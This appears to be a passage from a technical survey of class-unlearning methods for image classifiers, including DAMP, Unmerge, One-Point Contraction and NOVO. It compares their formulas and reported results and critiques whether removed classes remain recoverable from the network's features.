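Hatami and colleagues also removed nine CIFAR-10 classes from CNN-5, one after another. After each round, DAMP's average accuracy on all the classes removed so far was at most 0.1%. Random relabelling did much worse. After its second round, accuracy was 0% on automobiles, the class just removed, but averaged 44.5% across airplanes and automobiles, so accuracy on airplanes had returned to about 89%. Such a complete recovery suggests that the later rounds trained on the earlier classes again with their correct labels, which would make the comparison unfair.

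### Selectivity

To measure the effect on features, Hatami and colleagues define a selectivity score for each layer:

$$\text{selectivity} = \big(\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{orig}}_f - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{new}}_f\big) - \big(\mathrm{ACC}^{\text{orig}}_r - \mathrm{ACC}^{\text{new}}_r\big).$$

$\mathrm{AUC}_f$ is the probability that a linear probe gives a random forget image a higher "forget" score than a random retain image, so 50% means the probe cannot tell them apart. $\mathrm{ACC}_r$ is a probe's accuracy at telling the retain classes from one another. Selectivity is the drop in $\mathrm{AUC}_f$ minus the drop in $\mathrm{ACC}_r$, which is exactly 0 for logit masking. For example, an edit that lowers $\mathrm{AUC}_f$ from 98% to 88% and $\mathrm{ACC}_r$ from 90% to 87% has a selectivity of 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points.

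When Hatami and colleagues removed cats and dogs from CNN-5, the existing methods had low or negative selectivity. DAMP had higher selectivity, closer to the retrained network's. In a separate test with frogs, DAMP also matched the retrained network's similarities between last-stage features better than the other methods did.

A higher score isn't always better, because an edit that scrambled the forget images more than retraining does could score above the reference. The feature comparisons also use only CNN-5, which has no shortcut connections, so they do not test whether the edits work as well in a ResNet or a transformer.

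Hatami and colleagues argue that DAMP does not hide the class in the head, because it leaves the biases unchanged. Changing a bias can hide a class. Lowering the bias for frogs by 5.5 reduced accuracy on frogs to 19%, with retain accuracy still at 90%. But DAMP edits the head's weights, and that may be enough to stop the network from predicting the class. Applying only the fifth edit and measuring the remaining forget accuracy would test this.

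### When the forget direction disappears

The direction $q$ exists only if the forget mean lies outside the span of the retain means. The head of CNN-5 takes 128 features as input. On Tiny ImageNet, removing ten classes leaves 190 retain means. These almost certainly span all 128 dimensions, in which case $d$ is zero apart from rounding errors. DAMP skips a direction only if $d$ is shorter than $10^{-8}$, but rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic can easily be larger. The method may therefore have scaled rounding errors up to length 1 and removed arbitrary directions.

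The results fit this explanation. CNN-5 lost 4.5 points of retain accuracy when DAMP removed one Tiny ImageNet class and 20 points when it removed ten. On CIFAR-100, where there are fewer retain means than features, CNN-5 lost at most 0.2 points. ResNet-18, whose head takes 512 features, lost 1.2 points when DAMP removed ten Tiny ImageNet classes. But ten directions out of 128 seem too few to explain a 20-point loss on their own, so something else may have contributed.

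The problem is less obvious in early convolutions. A mean patch in a layer with 64 input channels has 576 entries, but the nine entries for each channel are averages over almost the same positions, so the patch contains only about 64 distinct numbers. With 99 retain classes, most of what remains in $d$ comes from differences at the edges of the image. DAMP still scales $d$ to length 1, and only the depth factor keeps the edit small.

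DAMP also depends on the features having a nonzero average, so it does not subtract the overall mean first. If the classes are the same size, subtracting it makes the class means sum to zero, as in the simplex geometry that POUR uses, and the direction $d$ would be zero in every network.

### Edits that overshoot

Hatami and colleagues say the formula for $\alpha$ has no hyperparameters to tune. But according to the supplement, they raised $\alpha$ by a fixed constant in some experiments, and for the vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet they added 3.0 to every value. Because the formula gives values between 0 and 1, all five strengths were then between 3 and 4.

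At $\alpha = 1$, the edit deletes the component along $q$. Above 1, it reverses the component's sign, and above 2, it also increases the component's magnitude. With $\alpha = 3.5$, a component of 1 becomes −2.5. In the head, this has much the same effect as flipping the forget row.

The larger values also undo most of the depth ramp. $\alpha$ is 3.0 to 3.2 in the first stage and at most 4.0 in the last, so early layers are edited with at least three quarters of the maximum strength. Yet retain accuracy only fell from 37.60% to 37.51%. Either these directions barely matter to the retain classes at any depth, or the residual stream bypasses most of the edits. In both cases, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers need especially gentle edits.

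### Separating shared and private variation

DAMP's closest forerunner uses more than the class means. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, apply singular value decomposition to each layer's inputs, once for a sample of forget images and once for a sample of retain images. The decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions and, for each one, its share $s$ of the inputs' total squared size. Every direction then gets an importance weight

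$$\lambda = \frac{\beta s}{(\beta-1)s+1},$$

where $\beta$ is a scale to be tuned, with one value for the forget set and another for the retain set. (Kodge and colleagues call it $\alpha$.) If $U$ holds the directions and $\Lambda$ their weights, $P = U\Lambda U^\top$ is a soft projection that keeps important directions and shrinks the rest. The new weights are

$$W' = W\big(I - P_f(I - P_r)\big)^\top.$$

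For removing cats from a VGG11 (an 11-layer convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the best scales were 3 for the forget set and 100 for the retain set. If both decompositions contain the same direction and it has a 10% share in each set, its forget weight is 0.25 and its retain weight is 0.92. The edit then removes $0.25 \times (1 - 0.92)$, or 2%, of the layer's response to that direction. If the forget share stays at 10% but the retain share is only 0.1%, the retain weight is 0.09 and the edit removes 23%. DAMP protects only the retain means, whereas this method also protects directions in which the retain images vary around their means.

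The method needs few images, but it does require a search. Kodge and colleagues try many pairs of scales and keep the network with the best combination of high retain accuracy and low forget accuracy on a sample of training images. They found the search necessary, perhaps because some classes resemble the retain classes more than others do. In tests that removed one class at a time, average results were:

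| Network | Dataset | Retain accuracy, original (%) | Retain accuracy, edited (%) | Forget accuracy, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.89 | 94.19 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.64 | 73.60 | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.01 | 78.47 | 0.20 |

The ImageNet edit used only about 1,500 images. After the cat class was removed from the VGG11, the network labelled more cats as dogs than as any other class. A retrained network also gave many cats the labels of other animals, so in how it relabels cats, the edit comes closer to retraining than a method that assigns random labels does.

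### Projecting only the final features

ESC (Erasing Space Concept) edits only the features at the end of the backbone. Lee and colleagues collect the final feature vectors of the forget images and find their main directions by singular value decomposition. They then remove the first few percent of these directions from every feature vector before it reaches the head. Because they use no retain images, they cannot check whether the retain classes depend on the same directions. A trained version, ESC-T, removes individual entries of these directions instead of whole directions.

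Lee and colleagues reject the retrained network as a goal. A person who asks for deletion, they argue, will not accept that the network can still recognise them by using what it learned from others. They therefore want a new linear probe to fail on the removed classes. After removing a tenth of the classes, they trained probes on the features and measured accuracy on the removed classes' training images:

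| Dataset and network | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | ESC (%) | ESC-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 98.40 | 41.28 | 8.53 | 29.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 83.06 | 54.66 | 0.27 | 8.59 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT | 95.55 | 66.56 | 0.27 | 1.36 |

By this test, both versions of ESC remove more than retraining does. With ESC, a probe's test accuracy on the retain classes fell from 70.54% to 65.74% on CIFAR-100 but stayed at about 89% on Tiny ImageNet.

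The scores for ESC are at or below guessing. This is surprising because, if the projection moves the forget images close to the origin, a probe trained on all classes could still recognise them, as it could after POUR-D. A low score may therefore mean that this probe missed the class, and new probes have recovered classes after ESC. The edit is also easy to undo because, like POUR-P, it amounts to a change in the head, so anyone with the weights can read the features before the projection.

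### Subtracting what training added

Tang and colleagues edit the change that training made to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Their method, Unmerge, starts from the difference $\tau$ between a layer's trained weights and its pretrained ones. For a network trained from scratch, they treat the starting weights as zero. Unmerge looks for the part of $\tau$ that belongs to the forget classes, $\tau_f$, by minimising

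$$\lVert(\tau-\tau_f)P_f\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert\tau_f P_r\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\lVert\tau_f\rVert_F^2.$$

$P_f$ and $P_r$ project onto the main directions of the forget and retain inputs. The first term makes $\tau_f$ account for the response to forget inputs, the second penalises effects on retain inputs, and the third keeps the edit small. The new weights are $W' = W - \alpha\tau_f$.

In the exact solution, each forget direction gets a gain of

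$$g = \frac{1}{1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the cosine of its angle with the retain space. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 5$, a direction that the retain images do not use has a gain of 0.67, and one that they fully share has a gain of 0.15. (Tang and colleagues stop the optimisation after 100 steps, so the actual gains can differ.)

The retain penalty was essential. Tang and colleagues score networks by how closely their forget, retain and test accuracies match a retrained network's, with 1 for a perfect match. When they removed the five tree classes of CIFAR-100 from a pretrained ResNet-50, using forget directions chosen by variance, the score was 0.987 with all three terms and 0.480 with only the first, with the best $\alpha$ for each. Scores fell less for directions from probes that separate forget from retain images, from 0.97 to 0.62 and from 0.95 to 0.81. The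 main directions of the forget images are therefore largely shared with other classes, and subtracting them without a penalty damages those classes.

Averaged over three groups of five classes, the variance-based version had 0.1% forget accuracy and 79.3% test accuracy. Kodge and colleagues' method had 0.3% and 77.6%, and retraining had 80.5% test accuracy. Tang and colleagues also removed ten cat and dog classes from a network trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet. Forget accuracy was 17.7% with Kodge and colleagues' method and 0.5% with the best version of Unmerge.

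Unmerge also subtracts more than training added along a private direction. For the probe-based directions in the pretrained network, Tang and colleagues used $\alpha = 2.5$, which multiplied by a gain of 0.67 gives 1.7. The edit therefore reverses what training added, at about two thirds of its original size. The researchers think this is necessary because some information about the class being removed lies outside the chosen directions. If so, a few directions per layer don't contain the whole class, and the edit has to make them count against the class to outweigh the rest. This might also explain the large $\alpha$ values in DAMP.

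Another experiment shows that Unmerge acts on what the images of a class have in common. Tang and colleagues used it to try to remove only half the training images of each tree class. Accuracy on the other half, which they meant to keep, fell to between 67% and 73%, compared with at least 99.9% in a retrained network.

The evidence from the features is mixed. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the forget and retain features just before the head, and compared it with the same distance in a retrained network. For networks trained from scratch, the relative gap to retraining fell from 0.67 before the edit to about 0.10 after the probe-based versions. For pretrained networks, it rose from 0.22 to between 0.25 and 0.32, so Unmerge moved these features slightly further from those of the retrained network. Tang and colleagues also point out that this distance does not show whether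 a probe can still read the class.

### Which depths need editing

DAMP cannot show that early layers need smaller edits, because its factor $\ell/L$ makes those edits smaller by design. Hatami and colleagues compared this ramp with a uniform $\alpha$ at every stage when removing the frog class from CIFAR-10 networks. Weak uniform edits left some forget accuracy, and strong ones reduced retain accuracy more than the ramp did. But their charts span only 3 points of retain accuracy for CNN-5 and less than 2 for ResNet-18, so even strong uniform edits reduced it only slightly. A reversed ramp, or the probe factor without the ramp, would have been a better test of the role of depth.

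Kodge and colleagues' formula has no term for depth, yet it changed VGG11's weights more in later layers. This is better evidence that class-specific directions are stronger there. However, accuracy on the forgotten class rose with each additional early layer they left unedited, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. The small edits to early layers therefore also contributed to the forgetting.

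Tang and colleagues, in contrast, found that Unmerge worked best on ResNet-50 when it skipped at least the first 35 of the 53 convolutions. Skipping them preserved the forgetting and improved retain and test accuracy by 2 to 5 points compared with editing every layer. In a small vision transformer, the best versions skipped the first 32 or 40 of 49 linear layers. They expect the best layers to skip to depend on the request, since forgetting a colour or texture would presumably require edits to earlier layers.

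The two results may differ because the edits differ in strength. If each of eight layers passes on 80% of a direction, and the effects multiply, only 17% remains after all eight. Editing only the last two would leave 64%. A method that shrinks directions gently therefore needs to edit many layers. Unmerge overshoots in the layers it edits, so it can work with fewer. Neither experiment separates the effect of depth from the total strength of the edit. Habbati and colleagues' frozen-layer test also showed that training only the early layers can stop a network from predicting a class.

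DAMP and Unmerge always edit the head, Kodge and colleagues' method edits it even when skipping early layers, and ESC is equivalent to changing it. Forget accuracy therefore cannot show how much of the backbone an edit has to change.

The class also stays readable in the layers that an edit skips. With variance-based directions, Unmerge skips at least 45 convolutions, which leaves the first three stages of ResNet-50 unchanged. In Fröhlich and colleagues' ResNet-50, also trained on CIFAR-100, a linear probe on the third stage was almost as accurate as one on the fourth. If the same is true of Tang and colleagues' networks, someone with the edited weights could train a new classifier on the third stage and recognise the removed classes almost as well as before.

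## Training features to lose a class or to keep it separable

Researchers can train the backbone with a loss that acts on the features, rather than calculating an edit to the weights. *FG-OrIU* (2026) describes one such method, motivated by evidence that earlier methods that mainly constrain the output can leave information about the removed classes in the features. After those methods were applied, retraining the head on frozen features restored 15% to 70% of the original performance on the removed classes. Some researchers apply feature losses to a trained network, and others prepare for removal during the first training run.

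### A head that follows the class means

Ordinary unlearning can succeed by turning the forget class's row of the head away from its class mean. Gao and colleagues propose a head that rules this out. At the start of every epoch they compute the mean feature vector of each class, including the forget class, and set the head's rows to

$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_G\rVert}.$$

The head then stays frozen for the epoch while an existing unlearning loss, such as random relabelling, updates the backbone. The gradient reaches every layer of the backbone, but the loss depends only on the last feature vector.

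If the forget images move as a group into another class's region, as they can with an ordinary frozen head, the forget row follows them at the next epoch, and the network classifies them correctly again. Lowering forget accuracy permanently requires breaking up the group or mixing it with other classes.

The table shows the results of removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. UNSIR trains the network on noise that maximises the loss for the forget class, then trains it on retain images to repair the damage. The probe columns give a linear probe's accuracy on the forget class.

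| Method | Ordinary head: probe (%) | Class-mean head: probe (%) | Class-mean head: forget accuracy (%) | Class-mean head: retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

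The retrained network had 94.74% retain accuracy, and a probe on its features scored 77.35%. In Gao and colleagues' results, the class-mean head brought probe accuracy below the retrained network's in 19 of 30 combinations of method, dataset and number of removed classes, although they write that it does so consistently. The exceptions include random relabelling and SalUn on CIFAR-10. When 20 Tiny ImageNet classes were removed, only UNSIR had lower probe accuracy than the retrained network.

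UNSIR with the class-mean head gave the strongest result. Its probe accuracy was below the retrained network's in all six settings. When one class was removed, retain accuracy was lower than the original network's by about 2 points on both CIFAR datasets and by 4.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. The network still labelled 13% of the CIFAR-10 forget images correctly, but masking the forget class's score would remove those predictions without changing the features. With random relabelling, however, the class-mean head mostly prevented forgetting in both the output and the features.

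### Pulling forget features to the origin

One-Point Contraction, which Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OPC*, gives the forget images a definite destination. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert f(x)\rVert_2\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of class scores. The first term is ordinary training on the retain set, and the second pulls the scores of every forget image towards zero. As with the class-mean head, the gradient reaches the whole backbone, but no term constrains the features of earlier layers directly.

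Jung and colleagues connect this with uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability, and its maximum for $K$ classes is $\log K$, when every class gets the same share. They proved that if the score vector is no longer than $r$, the entropy of the prediction is greater than

$$\log\!\Big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{K/(K-1)}\;r}\Big).$$

The most confident prediction from a score vector of length $r$ has one high score and equal scores for all other classes, with a gap of $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}\,r$ between them. With ten classes, the highest possible probability for any class is 24% at length 1 and 96% at length 5. As $r$ goes to zero, the bound approaches $\log K$.

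A revised version from August 2026, *One-Point Contraction*, calls contraction equivalent to maximum entropy. But the bound shows only that short score vectors give uncertain predictions, and the converse needs further conditions. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so equal scores give maximum entropy even when they are large. Small scores do not guarantee small features either. The head of a ResNet-18 turns 512 features into ten scores, so the features can vary along at least 502 directions without changing any score.

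Jung and colleagues' measurements include a counterexample. They removed the airplane, automobile and bird classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then used CKA to compare the last features of the resulting network with those of the original. Bad Teacher, one of the other methods, trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised network on the images to be forgotten.

| Network | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA, forget images | CKA, retain images |
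|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.40 | 94.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 91.70 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Bad Teacher | 95.29 | 7.53 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| SalUn | 94.79 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| One-Point Contraction | 93.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

For Bad Teacher, CKA on forget images was only 0.04 for the scores but 0.70 for the features. One-Point Contraction did change the features, with a CKA of 0.10. Simply shrinking all the forget features would have left CKA at 1, so the forget images are also arranged differently relative to one another. This change is much larger than the one retraining makes, and it lowers retain accuracy by 1.3 points.

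### Compressing the final features

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, start from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They insert a small trainable map $g$ between the backbone and the head. The new features should preserve what the old ones contain about retain images and reveal nothing about forget images. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so they minimise upper bounds on it, which under their Gaussian assumptions become squared distances:

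$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Ave}_{x\in D_r}\lVert z - g(z)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Ave}_{x_f\in D_f,\;x\in D}\lVert z - g(z_f)\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ and $z_f$ are the backbone's final features for $x$ and $x_f$, and $\beta$ is 0.001. The first term keeps the features of retain images where they are. The second pulls the features of each forget image towards those of all the images in the dataset, and therefore towards their mean, the point with the smallest average squared distance to them.

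In the standard version, $g$ is linear. When Almudévar and Ortega removed five CIFAR-100 classes from a WideResNet, retain accuracy fell from 73.8% to 73.4%, and forget accuracy was 0.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, removing ten classes lowered retain accuracy from 59.7% to 58.7%, and forget accuracy was 0.6%. Training the map was 233 times as fast as retraining.

A second version uses the rows of the head in place of retain features, so it needs no retain images. Its retain accuracy was lower, at 69.3% and 51.6%. It worked best when $g$ had a hidden layer, and Almudévar and Ortega suspect that a linear map is not flexible enough. Neural collapse is a more specific possible reason, because the forget row of a collapsed head is minus the sum of the retain rows. Any linear map that leaves every retain row unchanged therefore leaves the forget row unchanged too.

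The method does not change any layer of the backbone. A linear $g$ followed by a linear head is equivalent to a different linear head, as with POUR-P. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the original features still encode the forget class and that the method protects only against people who cannot see inside the network. They suggest training the whole backbone with the same losses, which would remove this limitation but require more computation.

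### Objectives at several depths

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, apply losses at all four stages of a ResNet-50. They attach a side branch of convolutional layers with its own classifier to each of the first three stages. At every stage $\ell$, one loss trains the classifier on retain images, and another pushes the features of forget images towards those of retain images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{4} w_\ell\,\big(1.5\,\mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\text{forget}} + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\text{retain}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Ave}_{i,j}\; z^\ell_i\cdot z^\ell_j.$$

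Here $z^\ell_i$ and $z^\ell_j$ are the features of a forget image and a retain image, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. The weights $w_\ell$ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so deeper stages count for more. The branches need 80 epochs of training on the full dataset, with the backbone frozen, before 20 epochs of unlearning. Only the backbone and its original head remain after unlearning.

The main experiment removes 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Lee, Kim and Kim report CKA with the original network and the Information Difference Index (IDI), which estimates how much information the features contain about the forget labels. The IDI is 1 for the original network and 0 for the retrained one, and the table gives its absolute value. Forget accuracy was at most 0.3% in every unlearned version.

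| Version | Retain accuracy (%) | CKA, forget images | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 77.62 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Losses at the last stage only | 75.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Losses at the last two stages | 71.46 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Forget loss at all stages, retain loss at the last only | 74.40 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Both losses at all stages | 73.84 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Both losses at all stages, early stages weighted most | 74.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

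The version that acts only at the last stage is an earlier method, Contrastive Unlearning. Both versions used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Acting at several depths brought IDI much closer to the retrained network's value but lowered retain accuracy by 1.7 points.

The last two stages alone give most of that improvement, and adding the first two mainly restored retain accuracy. The retain loss also accounts for much of the change in the features, since applying only the forget loss at every stage lowered CKA to 0.59 rather than 0.39. Some of the effect may therefore come from training the backbone against new classifiers, regardless of the forget loss.

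Lee, Kim and Kim count a lower CKA as better, but the retrained network's CKA was 0.86. Compared with that network, their method changed the features far too much. Random relabelling reached a CKA of 0.03 in the same experiment by ruining the network, which had only 9% retain accuracy afterwards. IDI is better evidence because it uses the retrained network as its zero point, but it covers only the last three blocks of the fourth stage, so it does not test whether the losses at earlier stages removed anything there.

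Adding the side branches made little difference to two other methods. With DUCK, which moves forget images towards the centres of wrong classes, CKA fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 and IDI from 0.54 to 0.51. With COLA, both measures barely changed. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, a version that applied the retain loss only at the end had an IDI of 0.48, much further from the retrained network than on ResNet-50.

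A test with birds is more troubling. Lee, Kim and Kim also removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to a separate dataset of 200 bird species. They then classified the photographs in that dataset by their nearest neighbours in each network's features:

| Network | Retain accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.92 | 43.00 |
| Retrained | 74.27 | 22.82 |
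| Losses at the last stage only | 73.49 | 46.73 |
| Losses at all stages | 72.14 | 45.46 |
| DUCK | 70.89 | 29.09 |

Retraining nearly halved the accuracy on birds, while applying the losses at all four stages raised it slightly. Measured by CKA, the two methods changed the forget features by about the same amount (0.78 for the losses and 0.79 for retraining). But the features trained with the losses still separated bird species as well as the original ones did, possibly because moving points closer together does not necessarily change which of them are neighbours.

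*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares the features of networks after unlearning with those of both the original and the retrained network. When one class was removed from each of the 20 groups in CIFAR-100, methods with similar standard scores produced markedly different features. In a small vision transformer trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, most methods for removing one digit left the features close to the original ones.

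### A class gathered at one point

Three of these losses target a single point or direction. One-Point Contraction sends forget images to the origin, and Almudévar and Ortega's map sends them to the mean of the dataset. The forget loss in *Erase at the Core*, as written, is lowest when every forget image points in the same direction as the average retain image.

Giving every forget image the same features makes the images indistinguishable from one another, but those features may still identify the class. Almudévar and Ortega's condition is that the new features carry no information about which forget image produced them. Any constant vector meets this condition, even one far from the features of all the retain images. In their two-dimensional illustration, the forget images merged with neighbouring classes, but two dimensions leave little empty space. In a collapsed network with hundreds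 of dimensions, the forget class would lie at the centre, separate from the other classes, as it would after POUR-D.

CKA computed only on forget images would not detect this, because it compares those images only with one another. Jung and colleagues also fitted a new linear head to the features and recovered little, but their formula for that head has no bias term, and without one a linear classifier cannot pick out a class at the origin. For CIFAR-10 they also normalised the features, which would hide differences in length if they scaled each vector separately. When they instead mapped the features back to the original ones, accuracy on the three removed classes was about 30%, which they call chance level. But guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and 30% is close to the 33% expected if a classifier could tell that an image came from one of the three removed classes but not which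 one.

Jung and colleagues' test on individual images is the clearest warning. They removed a random tenth of the SVHN training images, which included every digit. The contracted network classified 92.6% of new test images correctly but only 7.5% of the removed ones, whereas a retrained network classified 92.9% of the removed images correctly. To fail on the removed images and succeed on similar ones, the contracted network has to distinguish between them, so anyone who has one of the removed images could probably tell that it had been removed.

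Jung and colleagues reply that retrained networks also give forget images shorter feature vectors and more uncertain predictions, so a class near the origin resembles one the network has never seen. The revised paper adds that forgotten images land in a region the network treats as unfamiliar. On SVHN, a membership inference attack was only slightly more successful against their network than against the retrained one (0.607 and 0.583), a difference they do not consider significant. They also reject the goal of imitating a retrained network and aim instead to make the forgotten data useless to the network.

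Comparing the forget class with other unfamiliar classes would strengthen the first two replies. If both landed in the same place, one could tell from the location only that an image was unfamiliar. The membership inference result is less reassuring, since the attack failed to detect an 85-point difference in accuracy. The marking matters most to a person who wants no trace of having been in the data.

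The class-mean head is less prone to this problem. If the forget images cluster away from the other classes, the head's row for the forget class moves with them, because that row is the mean of their features. Accuracy on the forget images then rises, so the loss discourages a separate cluster.

### Giving each class its own channels

Ordinary networks can classify well with few class-selective units. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ERM-KTP*, make the channels of the last convolutional layer selective by training. They add a matrix $G$ with one row per class and one column per channel, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Training alternates between two kinds of epoch. In one kind the network works normally. In the other, the row for the image's true class multiplies the channels:

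$$a'_k = G_{yk}\,a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of channel $k$ and $y$ is the label. One penalty keeps $G$ sparse, and another, the sum of $G_c\cdot G_{c'}$ over all pairs of classes, discourages classes from sharing channels. The rows ended up with no measurable overlap. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, each class had about six of the 64 channels.

To remove a class, Lin and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the original network's last convolutional layer, except for that class's channels. They set the head's weights from those channels to zero and delete the original network.

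The cost in accuracy depends on which baseline one uses. Lin and colleagues report two different accuracies for the standard networks:

| Dataset | Standard network, first comparison (%) | Standard network, second comparison (%) | With class channels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.4 |

The class channels lowered accuracy by about one point on the two CIFAR datasets, measured against the higher figures. Training took 6% to 28% longer. After four CIFAR-10 classes were removed, accuracy on the other six was 96.1%, compared with 96.3% for a retrained network.

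Lin and colleagues tested for leftover information by training the networks on the removed classes again. Networks unlearned by fine-tuning or random labels recovered their old accuracy after about 50 epochs, while their own network needed about 100, as did the retrained network. This is better evidence than forget accuracy, but it comes from one small network on one dataset. The matrix separates classes only in the last convolutional layer. The earlier layers are still shared by all the classes, and without probing them, it is unclear how much information about the removed classes they keep.

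### Keys that switch a class on

*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) also prepares the network in advance. It passes the features through a large set of key-value pairs and removes a class by masking the pairs that the class's images activate most often. Accuracy on the removed class fell to the level of guessing, while accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at about 93%.

*NOVO* (Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) adds class keys to a vision transformer. Each class's key is a set of learned weights. The user supplies a list of permitted classes and a list of withdrawn ones, and small networks use the keys to turn each list into a token. The transformer receives these two tokens alongside the class token and the image patches, with fresh copies of the list tokens at every layer. The head reads the final states of the class token and both list tokens.

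During training, Roy and colleagues draw the lists at random for every batch and minimise

$$\beta\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{permitted}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{withdrawn}} + \frac{\tau}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{withdrawn}}}.$$

The first term trains the network to classify images of permitted classes. The second pushes the scores of all withdrawn classes towards the same value, and the third penalises correct answers on images from withdrawn classes. The permitted lists need to be random. When they matched the classes in the batch, the network learned to ignore the keys, and forget accuracy was still 88.6% after ten CIFAR-100 classes were withdrawn.

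The cost in accuracy is small. The table compares a standard ViT-B/16 with the keyed one:

| Dataset | Standard (%) | Keyed, no class withdrawn (%) | Classes withdrawn | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 1 | 97.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 10 | 91.8 | 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.8 | 84.8 | 20 | 84.6 | 0.0 |

Withdrawing a class requires no further training and no images. Roy and colleagues write that withdrawal "irreversibly erases information", because predicting the class requires both the key and the weights. As evidence, they report a membership inference score of 2.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.2% for retrained networks and 97% for an ordinary network after they deleted the forgotten classes' rows from its head. But the membership inference attack examines only the network's predictions, which the training loss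 had already made uninformative for withdrawn classes.

Withdrawing a class's key leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. All the components that *NOVO* adds, including the keys for every class, have about 3% as many parameters as the backbone. Most of what the network learned about a class's appearance is therefore probably in the shared backbone weights, and withdrawing the key removes access to it.

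An experiment on CIFAR-20 supports this reading. Roy and colleagues withdrew single subclasses, such as rockets, from broader classes. Retrained networks still put 54.3% of the removed images in the right broader class. The keyed network did so for only 14.4%, though it classified 96.7% of the remaining images correctly. The keyed network must still be able to recognise rockets, because it treats them so differently from similar vehicles.

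Someone with the weights could test the claim of irreversible erasure by freezing them and training a new key on a few images of the withdrawn class. If accuracy returned quickly, the network had still contained the information needed to recognize that class.

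## Recovering the removed class from an unlearned network

A recovery audit tests whether someone can get a class back from a network that has supposedly lost it. Training a new key for a withdrawn class would be one such audit. How much an auditor can recover depends on what they have. A customer with labelled photographs can train a new classifier on the network's features. The company that did the unlearning can also compare the network with the original. Someone who has only downloaded the weights may have no images at all. In each case, the result means little unless the auditor also runs the same test on a network that never saw the class.

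### Training a new head on labelled images

Random relabelling, SalUn and SCRUB each reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, but linear probes trained by Gao and colleagues still correctly classified 92.49%, 92.57% and 74.79% of the forget images, respectively. When random relabelling was used to remove the airplane class, forget accuracy dropped to almost zero within the first few iterations, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

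*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports a similar test on a ResNet-18 that included methods that edit weights or features directly. All of them had reduced forget accuracy to within 0.02 points of 0%. A probe then recovered 70.24% of the forget set after Selective Synaptic Dampening, the same share after POUR-D, and 83.38% after POUR-P. The POUR results fit the prediction that a probe can still find a class at the origin. Cai and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-100, where a probe recovered 75.1% of one removed class after POUR-P.

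### What a network can tell about a class it never saw

A probe on Gao and colleagues' retrained networks recognised 77.35% of the images of a missing CIFAR-10 class and 85.20% of those of a missing CIFAR-100 class. A network has to learn features for fur, wheels and hulls to tell cats from trucks and ships, and a new class is usually a new combination of such features, so the probe only has to learn how to combine them.

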